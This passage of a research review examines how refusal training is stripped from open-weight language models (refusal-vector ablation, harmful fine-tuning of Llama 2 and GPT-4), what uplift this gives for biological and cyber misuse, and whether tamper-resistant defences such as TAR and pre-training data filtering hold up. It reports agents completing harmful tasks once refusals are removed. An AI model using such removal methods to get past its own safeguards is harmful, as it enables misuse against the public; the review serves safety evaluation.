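Fewer tests require the model to write a long technical answer. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) compared the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 before and after refusal removal on 20 harmless chemistry tasks. The model's score, based on comparing its answers with reference answers, fell from 0.87 to 0.81. The margins of error were 0.03 and 0.04, so the drop may be due to chance, and any real loss is small.

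### Unrestricted models as agents

In all these tests, the model gives a single answer. A program can also let a model act as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or an email account to work towards a goal step by step. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) deleted the refusal direction from two Llama 3.1 models and gave them 28 harmful and 24 harmless agent tasks.

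| Model | Harmful tasks completed (of 28) | Harmful tasks refused (of 28) | Harmless tasks completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 18 | 3 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, altered | 26 | 0 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | 18 | 7 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, altered | 26 | 0 | 19 |

The original models refused all 28 harmful requests in an ordinary chat but completed 18 of the same tasks when run as agents. Meta's safety training evidently did not carry over well from conversation to action, so the refusal rate in chat tests was a poor guide to what the original models would do with tools. Removing the refusal direction led each model to complete eight more tasks.

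For the 70-billion-weight model, the seven refusals that disappeared account for nearly all of that gain. The 8-billion-weight model had refused only three tasks, so lost refusals account for a smaller share of its gain. The paper says in a caption that the original 8-billion-weight model refused most of the harmful tasks, but its own table contradicts this. The researchers looked only at the final output of each task, so they may have missed refusals along the way.

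Both altered models completed slightly fewer of the 24 harmless tasks than the originals, one by two tasks and the other by three. Lermen and colleagues fairly call the drop small and not significant, but with so few tasks the test could not have detected a moderate loss. The harmful completions also call for caution, because for some tasks the only evidence of success was the agent's own report. In others, the agent sent emails and payments to simulated recipients that gave prepared replies, so the results show that it attempted the task but not whether a real person would have believed a fraudulent message.

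Tests on short tasks may miss damage that longer tasks would reveal. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones. More capable models lost less ability, and the strongest, Opus 4.6, lost very little under nearly all the attacks when it could reason at length. But losses tended to persist on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, and they appeared substantial in a preliminary test of agents. The attacks were prompts that left the models' weights unchanged, so the results may not hold for an open-weight model with altered weights.

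## Whether removal lets people do more harm

The fourth premise of the BadLlama argument is that the abilities that removing refusals makes available cause serious harm, or will in later models. A useful answer from an altered model does not show this, because the person asking may have been able to get it elsewhere. US senators heard arguments on both sides of this question the month before the BadLlama papers appeared.

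On 13 September 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a closed-door forum on AI with almost two dozen technology executives, advocates, and civil rights and labour leaders (Fortune, 2023). Tristan Harris, a prominent campaigner for regulating social media, said his team had stripped the safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model had then given instructions for developing a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. This account comes from a Washington Post report, reprinted in the Press Herald, which cites two unnamed people familiar with the meeting.

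Accounts conflict on how the room reacted to the exchange. One senator remembered it as one of the few moments that caught people's attention, although the forum immediately moved on to the next speaker. In that account, the weapon was anthrax, Zuckerberg said a guide was available on YouTube, and Harris replied that it wasn't and that no video would be as detailed as the model anyway. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* reports that Zuckerberg found the same information with a quick Google search while the audience burst out laughing. An unnamed official told Politico that it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be".

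Benzinga based its story on Politico's and produced it partly with an automated writing tool, so the earlier accounts deserve more weight, though they too rely on unnamed sources. Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, confirms that he criticized Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. The reports do not identify the people who altered the model. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model's instructions would have worked without seeing its answer.

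Harris and Zuckerberg could both have been right, because Harris described what an altered model will answer, while Zuckerberg disputed that the answer gave anyone new information.

### Marginal risk

Zuckerberg's reply was an informal argument from marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or technologies that already exist, such as web search. In its simplest form:

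marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

They set out six steps for estimating it. Take the example of spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state agency would use a model differently.
2. Establish the existing risk. Fraudsters sent such messages long before language models could write them.
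3. Describe the existing defences, such as the filters built into email services.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. If the filters catch machine-written messages as well as human ones, the addition may be small.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is new. Models may also help here, for instance by improving the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

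Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They claimed only that the six could not show an increase in risk by themselves, not that they were wrong. The team included researchers at Meta and Hugging Face, which publish and host open models, but anyone can check the framework without trusting the team.

Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Attackers already had tools to find software flaws, defenders could run the same tools on their own systems, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models to find them. People had long faked sexual images with photo-editing software, but open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular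 person, and non-experts could then use the fine-tuned model, in some cases on a phone.

The answer also depends on what the release is compared with. If the baseline includes every open model already published, each new one may add very little risk. But if ten successive models each raise the chance of some harm by 1 percentage point, together they raise it by 10 points, even though each looks almost harmless next to its predecessor. Kapoor and colleagues caution that their framework cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

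More than two years later, few developers or researchers seem to have made the comparison properly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, recommends judging open models against existing tools and closed models, but says most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

### What an altered model adds to the alternatives

For many requests, a search engine is a good alternative to a language model. In a small check for HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found that ten minutes of searching was enough to fulfil half of a sample of AdvBench requests. In early 2024, RAND, a US research institute, and OpenAI each published a larger study of biological weapons, comparing people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite both as finding no significant increase in access to the information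 needed for an attack. OpenAI's researchers concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought even these cautious conclusions might go further than the evidence. RAND asked small groups to plan an attack, and OpenAI asked individuals to find key pieces of information. Neither study tested whether anyone could make a weapon. The studies therefore support Zuckerberg's reply as far as information is concerned, for the models of that time, but they don't show whether a model helps with the practical work of making one.

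People could also use the Llama 2 base model, which was never trained to refuse requests. It had much the same knowledge as the chat model, so removing the chat model's refusals mainly gave people a more convenient assistant.

Removing a model's safety training also added little for anyone who could already download an unrestricted model made by someone else. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) report in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* that an "uncensored" version of the smallest Llama 2 was public within two days of Meta's release.

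These two comparisons matter for a researcher deciding whether to publish an altered model. They are much less relevant to Meta's decision, since Meta supplied the base model, and the unrestricted versions of Llama 2 could not exist if it hadn't published the weights. A developer that counts such models as part of the existing risk is excusing its release by pointing to risks the release created.

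People can jailbreak a model without changing its weights. But the simple jailbreak that Lermen and colleagues tried worked only part of the time, so fine-tuning was more reliable. With fine-tuning, the user also doesn't have to find a new jailbreak whenever a company blocks the old one, and avoids the loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured in some jailbroken models.

### Fine-tuning a closed model

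The most capable alternative in late 2023 was GPT-4, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove its safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human preferences, as Meta did with Llama 2-Chat.) They could upload examples and choose how many times the training went through them, but had no access to the weights.

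They assembled several hundred requests that broke OpenAI's rules, collected answers, and kept the 340 harmful ones as examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on these examples, then tested both the original and the fine-tuned version on 59 other requests. The original gave harmful answers to four (6.8%) and the fine-tuned version to 56 (94.9%). The original's four were mild cases such as tax advice and an email promoting payday loans. The fine-tuned version scored close to the original on five general tests, including MMLU, where it scored 0.813 and the original 0.820.

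The fine-tuned model complied less often with requests unlike its training examples. The researchers wrote 16 harder requests, and it answered ten directly. It answered the other six only after a longer conversation designed to make it more likely to comply, an approach that did not work on the original model. The researchers called the answers in their two weapons examples useful but did not report testing the instructions.

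Zhan and colleagues estimated the whole cost at under $245, close to the BadLlama budget, for GPT-4, a model much more capable than Llama 2. But OpenAI did not yet offer GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. Zhan and colleagues had access through a red-teaming project with the company, and they estimated the price of training from the prices of other services. If the public had had the same access, Llama 2's release would have looked less important, since someone who wanted harmful answers could have got better ones from GPT-4.

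The training answers came from an unrestricted version of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. Zhan and colleagues did not test other sources of answers, so it is unclear how much this choice mattered. Still, the result shows that an altered open model can help remove refusals from a stronger closed one, so the risk from altered weights extends beyond what the altered model itself knows.

After the researchers disclosed their results, OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts out of customers' training data. The researchers' own examples still passed the filter when they wrote the paper, but OpenAI could improve it or stop offering fine-tuning. Meta had no such options with Llama 2. Kapoor and colleagues cite similar attacks as a reason not to assume that closed models are safe. The marginal risk of an open release depends on how well makers protect their closed models in practice.

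### A test with a pandemic virus

Gopal and colleagues went further than the BadLlama papers by giving people an unrestricted Llama 2 and a dangerous goal to pursue. Most of the team worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They recruited 17 people, none of them virology specialists, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants had one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic.

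The researchers chose this virus because it was once deadly but would probably not cause a severe pandemic now, since most people have some immunity from its modern descendants. They estimated a chance of about 95% that it would fail to spread.

Each participant could question two models with 70 billion weights each: Llama 2-Chat with its refusals intact, and a public unrestricted version that the researchers had trained further on virology papers. This extra training cost about $20 and made no noticeable difference. Participants could also search the web for papers and other material that the models could not supply. The researchers told them to be fully open about their pretended intentions, and 11 of the 17 followed this instruction closely.

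The original model nearly always refused, while the unrestricted one nearly always tried to help. The researchers compared the participants' conversations with a private checklist of the information needed along several possible routes. Nobody obtained enough to complete any route, although one person came very close. All but one participant found the unrestricted model much more helpful, though it invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of their time.

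Whenever the participants had missed a piece of information, the researchers asked the unrestricted model for it and found that it could supply it. They could get through the most accessible route in 30 minutes, as long as they recognized and ignored the model's mistakes. The result is therefore weak evidence about what beginners could do, because beginners, unlike the researchers, wouldn't know what a right answer looked like.

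The experiment also had no control group of similar people attempting the same task with only a search engine, so it could not show whether the model increased anyone's chances. Some participants might have done as well without a model, because the checklist came from information that was already public. Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to the paper and found that it gave no account of the existing risk and no evidence of marginal risk.

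One of the paper's authors later accepted much of this criticism in an online discussion. The team had considered a search-engine control but decided against it, and the author agreed that the results did not show that open models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts. Weak evidence like this can still influence policy. *Propaganda or Science*, a post criticizing a policy paper on open models, examined every source the paper cited on biological risk and found that none gave good evidence for the paper's conclusion.

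Gopal and colleagues told participants to be open about malicious intentions because they wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, which would refuse any request it recognized as dangerous. A real attacker would hide their purpose, and a model with its refusals intact may then answer, because many questions about laboratory technique look the same whether the person asking wants to make a vaccine or a weapon. The experiment therefore measured the difference between the two models under conditions that made it as large as possible.

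Gopal and colleagues also answered the objection that the information is already online. They argued that the model made the information easier to use, not that it revealed anything secret. They said it summarized papers, suggested search terms, and helped people judge quickly whether a plan was feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. This argument about persistence and motivation is reasonable, but an experiment lasting a few hours with volunteers cannot test it.

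They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet dangerous enough for open release to do more harm than good, but that later ones would be. In the revised version of their paper, Lermen and colleagues cited the RAND and OpenAI studies and said the misuse risk from current models was limited. They were also more worried about later models. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether that prediction has come true.

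### Novices in the laboratory

Making a biological weapon takes practical skill, and a clear written plan may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for realistic experiments with clear controls to replace tests that lack them. Before 2026, the few studies that had people do laboratory work had ten or fewer participants or covered only a short period.

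*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, describes a much larger trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks either with language models or with the internet alone. The tasks involved synthetic biology techniques that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers registered their methods in advance, chose their statistical analysis before learning who had been in which group, and had the results judged independently.

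Among novices with language models, 5.2% (about four out of 77) completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five out of 76) of those without. The models gave no measurable advantage on this outcome, so the trial is the best direct evidence against the idea that chatbots had already made laboratory biology easy for beginners.

So few people succeeded in either group that the result is also compatible with a real effect. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with the models, with a standard error of about 3.8 points. A range of two standard errors on either side of that difference runs from a drop of about 9 points to a rise of about 6. A rise of 6 points would nearly double the rate of 6.6%.

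The trial is only indirect evidence about refusal removal, because it compared people who had a model with people who did not, while removal changes which questions a model will answer. If the models gave novices no advantage, removing refusals would have helped them little on these tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed, and its results don't cover people who already have some training.

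The effect on trained people could matter more. The risk depends on whom the tools help most, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30,000 researchers already have the skills to assemble an influenza virus. Those people need little help from a chatbot, and novices may be unable to use the help they get. A model would probably make the most difference to someone who can work in a laboratory but doesn't know a particular technique. Hong and colleagues' trial did not include this group.

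Dario Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons covered the next two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026. Two months later, people in the field still described the danger as approaching. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026), summarizing a Financial Times report, reports one expert's warning of a coming "'Mythos' moment" for biology, a reference to an Anthropic model that can find flaws in most software. According to the same summary, the risks are harder to assess in biology than in cybersecurity. The evidence does not confirm Amodei's prediction for biology, but it is too thin to refute it.

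### How far open models trail closed ones

The evidence on cybersecurity is better, because researchers can safely test models on simulated targets. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had been testing models' hacking abilities since 2023, compared leading open-weight models with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI thought it had probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it had not tried special methods to improve their performance.

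This fits a broader estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, which in May 2026 put open models about four months behind closed ones. Both figures indicate how soon an open model is likely to match a closed one, but they don't directly measure the danger, which also depends on what the closed model can do and how well people have prepared.

The two figures support part of what Lermen and colleagues predicted. An open model's cyber abilities are now close to those of recent closed models, and anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals. The Decoder adds that the open models are much cheaper to run. If the gap holds for models like Mythos, people outside the leading companies will have similar abilities months after the closed version appears, and no company will be monitoring their use.

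The same delay gives defenders some protection. While only a closed model has a new ability, its maker can restrict access, and software companies can use the model to find and repair flaws. An attacker who later gets the same ability from an open model faces better-protected systems. AISI warned that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to make these repairs. Attackers can still exploit any flaw that nobody has repaired, and owners of old equipment may not install a repair for years, if ever.

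These results weaken one of the examples in the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who in 2024 judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low. They did so partly because they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Defenders still get the best models first, but their lead is shorter. Tests on simulated targets cannot show whether the balance has changed, which would take evidence from real attacks.

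Removing refusals adds the most risk when a closed model's safeguards work well and an open model is nearly as capable. If open models lag only slightly behind closed ones, the marginal risk is higher in one respect, because an attacker gives up less capability by choosing the open model. A short lag also makes a comparison at the time of release less reliable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as an example. It argues that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model's safeguards fail, and that later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further.

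### Demonstrations and recorded misuse

In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of unrestricted models. By then there was little doubt that altered models answer requests the originals refuse. A demonstration, like Harris's account to the Senate, can show lawmakers this, but it can't show that the answers are correct, or that they add anything to what a person could find elsewhere, unless someone qualified checks them and makes that comparison.

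Records of actual misuse avoid the artificial conditions of an experiment, and the clearest come from image models. Kapoor and colleagues describe several real incidents in which people used open models to create sexual images of others without consent, with demonstrable harm to the victims. The team cites an earlier automated service that had already produced more than 100,000 such images, but open models made it easier to target a particular person and harder for any company to stop the abuse. This is strong evidence that altered weights can increase harm, but it concerns image models, so it doesn't show that removing a chatbot's refusals has the same effect.

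For language models, the public evidence mostly shows adoption rather than harm. Lin and colleagues found criminals discussing unrestricted models on underground forums, and Garcia and colleagues classified a quarter of the applications they found as explicitly malicious. A forum post or a program on GitHub does not show that anyone lost money or that an attack succeeded, and even in a proven fraud, the fraudster might have been able to write the same message without a model. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues similarly couldn't tell whether the automated hacking tools in criminal advertisements really used open models. Semafor's summary states that terrorist groups already use AI, but not whether their models are open or altered.

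The lack of well-documented cases of harm is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a closed model. No company has logs of what people do with an altered model on their own computers, and people who receive a fraudulent message cannot reliably tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

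## Whether safeguards can survive fine-tuning

The fifth premise of the BadLlama argument is that no known technique stops people from undoing a model's safety training. In 2023, little research contradicted this. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), researchers have since proposed dozens of defences, and papers on them often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. If any of those reports holds up, developers can now publish weights with a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, an option Meta did not have with Llama 2.

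### How much effort a safeguard withstands

Tamper resistance is the amount of effort a safeguard withstands from someone who can alter the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls a safeguard durable if removing it by changing the weights is impossible or significantly harder. No safeguard withstands unlimited effort, because someone with enough data and computing power could train a new model that never had one. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers an attacker who can change the weights freely but has a reasonable computing budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning, and will not spend a significant fraction of what pre-training cost.

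A step is one update of the weights, which follows each batch of training examples. The number of steps says little without the size of the batches:

tokens processed = steps × examples per batch × tokens per example

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the longest attack in this literature. Models with 6.9 billion weights were fine-tuned for about 10,000 steps, with 16 examples of up to 2,048 tokens in each batch. The maximum would be 328 million tokens, and the paper reports 305 million. With 4 examples of 256 tokens in each batch, the same number of steps would cover only about 10 million.

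The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts its likely cost at about $200, or 2 cents per fine-tuning step. At that rate, an attacker would spend about $10 to break a defence that fails after 500 steps. Larger models cost more per step and may need more or fewer steps. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes with model size.

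Qi and colleagues compare evaluating safeguards to rating safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer can decide whether that is enough for what the safe will hold. Calling a model "robust" without stating the attacker's steps, data and computing leaves out the equivalent information.

Anyone claiming that a safeguard resists fine-tuning also has to state how much it reduces the model's capabilities. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. Tests of attacks need a similar condition. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped this condition and looked only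 for the highest harmfulness score, one model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. That model scored as very harmful but may have been too damaged to help anyone.

Most tests compare a model only before and after an attack, so they don't show how long the safeguard lasted. If one model's safeguards fail completely after 50 steps of fine-tuning and another's after 900, both models would get the same score at step 1,000. *TamperTest*, another benchmark, instead monitors the model throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single score.

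Lermen and colleagues suggested aiming for a clear guarantee that a model withstands LoRA fine-tuning up to a certain rank, a more modest goal than complete protection. Such a guarantee would limit the size of the change to the weights, however long the attacker trained. Its value would depend on the rank, because an attacker could get past a guarantee for rank 8 by training a somewhat larger adapter. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, going from rank 8 to rank 64 enlarges the adapter only from 0.2% to 1.6% of the matrix's size. Even a guarantee for rank 8 would improve on ordinary refusal training, which a rank-one change can defeat. The main defences published so far have no such guarantee and have only been shown to resist particular attacks.

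### Defending a fine-tuning service

A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can preserve safeguards much more easily than one that releases the weights, because it runs the training. It can screen the customer's data, change how the training works, or repair the model afterwards. Wei and colleagues tried to freeze safety-critical weights, which also can work only if whoever runs the training agrees to it.

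One method for repairing a model afterwards is Safe LoRA, from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. It starts from the difference between the chat model and the base model at each layer:

V = W(chat) − W(base)

V records everything that the developer's own fine-tuning changed, including the safety training. The customer's fine-tuning then produces an update to the layer, ΔW. Safe LoRA calculates a second version of the update, CΔW, which keeps only what fits the pattern of the developer's changes:

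C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖V‖ measures its overall size. If ΔW and CΔW are similar, the customer's fine-tuning has stayed close to the developer's, and the method leaves the update unchanged. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the method replaces ΔW with CΔW. The method needs no extra data or further training.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat after fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 rated the repaired model's answers at 1.055 on average, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. The repaired model scored 6.34 out of 10 for conversation. They needed to replace the update in about 11% of the layers, compared with up to 35% for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

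These results come from Safe LoRA's own developers. Even a perfect version would not have stopped BadLlama, because the company offering fine-tuning has to apply the repair after each customer's training, and a person who fine-tunes downloaded weights at home will leave it out. Hossain and colleagues explain that methods that act during or after fine-tuning depend on central control of the process. A developer who releases weights therefore has to build the whole defence into the model before publishing it.

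### Making harmful training fail

One way to do that is to prepare the weights so that the model is hard to train for harmful tasks. Henderson and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name "self-destructing models". During development, the developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model for a harmful task, then adjusts the starting weights so that this training makes as little progress as possible. The technique comes from meta-learning, a branch of machine learning, but reverses its usual aim of finding starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly.

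Henderson and colleagues worked with BERT-style models, an older kind, and Lermen and colleagues noted that the method requires a lot of computation. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a similar training objective on a modern chat model, it delayed the simulated attacker only briefly.

In 2024, Rosati and colleagues proposed representation noising, which trains a model so that its activations at every layer look like random noise when it reads harmful questions and answers. This is meant to remove the harmful information itself, so that later fine-tuning has nothing to recover.

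According to Qi and colleagues, Rosati's team reported that a model treated this way still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. The model was a 7-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat, which normally loses most of its refusals after training on 100 examples. The team made this claim only for fine-tuning, not for other ways of editing the weights, and acknowledged that some fine-tuning could still defeat the method.

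### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues combined both ideas in a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They first apply an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this one scrambles the model's activations on the relevant text, much as representation noising does. Then they strengthen it over 750 rounds of further training. In each round they copy the model, attack the copies with 64 steps of fine-tuning, and measure how the attacked copies behave. They then adjust the original weights to reduce a combined loss:

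loss = a × (average loss of the attacked copies on dangerous text) + b × (loss on ordinary text)

The first term is low when an attacked copy of the model spreads its probability over many candidates for the next token of a dangerous text. The second term keeps the model useful, partly by keeping its activations on ordinary text close to their original values. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two terms. For biology, the team set a to 4 and b to 1, which gave heavy weight to resistance against fine-tuning.

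They tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Original model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Best of four other methods after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
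| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

The other methods also suppressed some of the knowledge at first, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. TAR kept scores close to guessing, but it also lowered accuracy on other subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 points, about 10.6 on average.

The after-attack scores are averages over as many as 26 kinds of fine-tuning. A real attacker needs only one that works, and a low average doesn't rule that out. If 22 of the 26 attacks on the biology safeguard had restored none of the knowledge and the other four had restored all of it, the average would have been 34.6%, very close to the reported figure. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks succeeded, and argue that targeted training could protect against them.

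TAR did much less to protect refusals, which are what the BadLlama group removed. After fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary Llama 3 attempted 72.5% of harmful requests and the TAR version 63.9%, a difference an attacker would hardly notice. The TAR version also scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation, against 8.1 for the original.

### When other people ran the tests

Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested the published models for both representation noising and TAR, using only the kinds of attack that each method's developers had said it covered. They reproduced the reported figures, but small changes to the test gave drastically different results. In some runs, the Llama 2 model with representation noising became almost as harmful as one with no defence. With TAR, biology scores that should have stayed near 25% rose above 60%, close to the original model's level.

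Further tests revealed damage that the first ones had missed. TAR lowered Llama 3's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 74.4% to below 5%, because the model often produced nonsense. It also gave garbled answers to innocent questions such as "What is microbiology?". Even before any attack, the share of requests it answered in one set of harmful requests rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, apparently because training it to forget one dangerous subject had also weakened its refusals.

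Qi and colleagues thought that such defences might still raise an attacker's costs in some cases, and that future versions could improve. They objected mainly to broad claims. The version of the TAR paper that they tested claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while a later version, which cites their work, claims resistance to hundreds.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, a 2025 comparison by Che and colleagues also found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged unrelated abilities. The best method in that comparison was circuit breaking, which redirects the model's activations on harmful text so that they no longer carry the original information. But O'Brien and colleagues, citing Che's team among others, report that existing methods resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. Hossain and colleagues summarize a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues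 that found the same discrepancy across the field. Developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outsiders have confirmed several hundred at most.

TamperBench gives every model the same tests to help settle these disagreements. Hossain and colleagues put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings of each. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing ones. Every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack while keeping most of its general ability.

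Five of the 21 models were versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a published defence built in. The undefended model's worst (highest) score was 0.88. TAR lowered the worst score the most, by 0.12, but even before any attack the TAR model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to answer in the required format. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, preserved the model's ability but lowered the worst score only to 0.87.

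The team then applied each of seven defences to three models, using the recommended settings from the original papers. With four of the defences, the average score after malicious attacks on the two chat models was within 0.04 of the score with no defence. Two others badly damaged the Llama models without making them safe. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

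Recommended settings may not suit every model, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned two of the defences. They tested these against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. The best result came from Booster, a method meant to soften the effect of harmful updates. On the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, it cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. No version of either defence kept the score below 0.82 against full-strength fine-tuning.

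No refusal safeguard did better in this 2026 benchmark. Booster withstands a few dozen steps of training on mostly harmless data, which could protect a business that fine-tunes a model without noticing some bad examples in its dataset. Nobody deliberately removing refusals would limit their training in that way. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that resisting fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights. For refusals, the fifth premise therefore looks as sound as it did in 2023.

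### Leaving dangerous material out

All these defences try to control something the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK's AI Security Institute, instead tried to keep the model from learning it, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

They chose the biological knowledge covered by WMDP and filtered the text in two stages. The first stage searches every document for terms from a list and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them. This takes little computing, and it cleared about 92% of the pre-training documents. In the second stage, a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples classifies each remaining document by whether it concerns the unwanted subject. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model.

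The team then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but they scored no better than chance on a version of the biology questions that did not show the possible answers side by side.

O'Brien and colleagues used this version because a model can score well on the original WMDP questions without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random. The team's unfiltered model scored only about 50%, so the original test could barely have distinguished knowledge from this strategy. They also used a second set that excluded every question other models could answer without reading it.

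The attack described above trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted biology. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, over ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, whereas circuit breaking quickly failed under the same training.

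This is the strongest evidence against the fifth premise, but it is limited by the attacker's small budget. The computing probably cost about $200, which was also the upper limit for each BadLlama model. The attack used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", since anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

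O'Brien and colleagues expect that an attacker's obstacle would be data. Ten examples can undo refusals, but teaching a model a branch of biology takes a large body of accurate text. The WMDP datasets and test questions together cost over $200,000 to make, so the text alone must have cost less. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help, but they concede that nobody yet understands how much effort it takes to assemble dangerous material that works for fine-tuning.

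The models were also small, were not trained to follow instructions, and could not compete with other open models of their size. The result has not had the kind of outside test that changed the assessment of TAR. TamperBench can be used on filtered models, but Hossain and colleagues left them out of their study. Given how the earlier claims fared, the 10,000-step figure is best read as showing only that the developers' own attacks failed within that many steps. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that other attacks could probably draw out more.

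The team also added false information about the unwanted biology to the last phase of pre-training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even wrong text helped the models guess better.

### What filtering cannot remove

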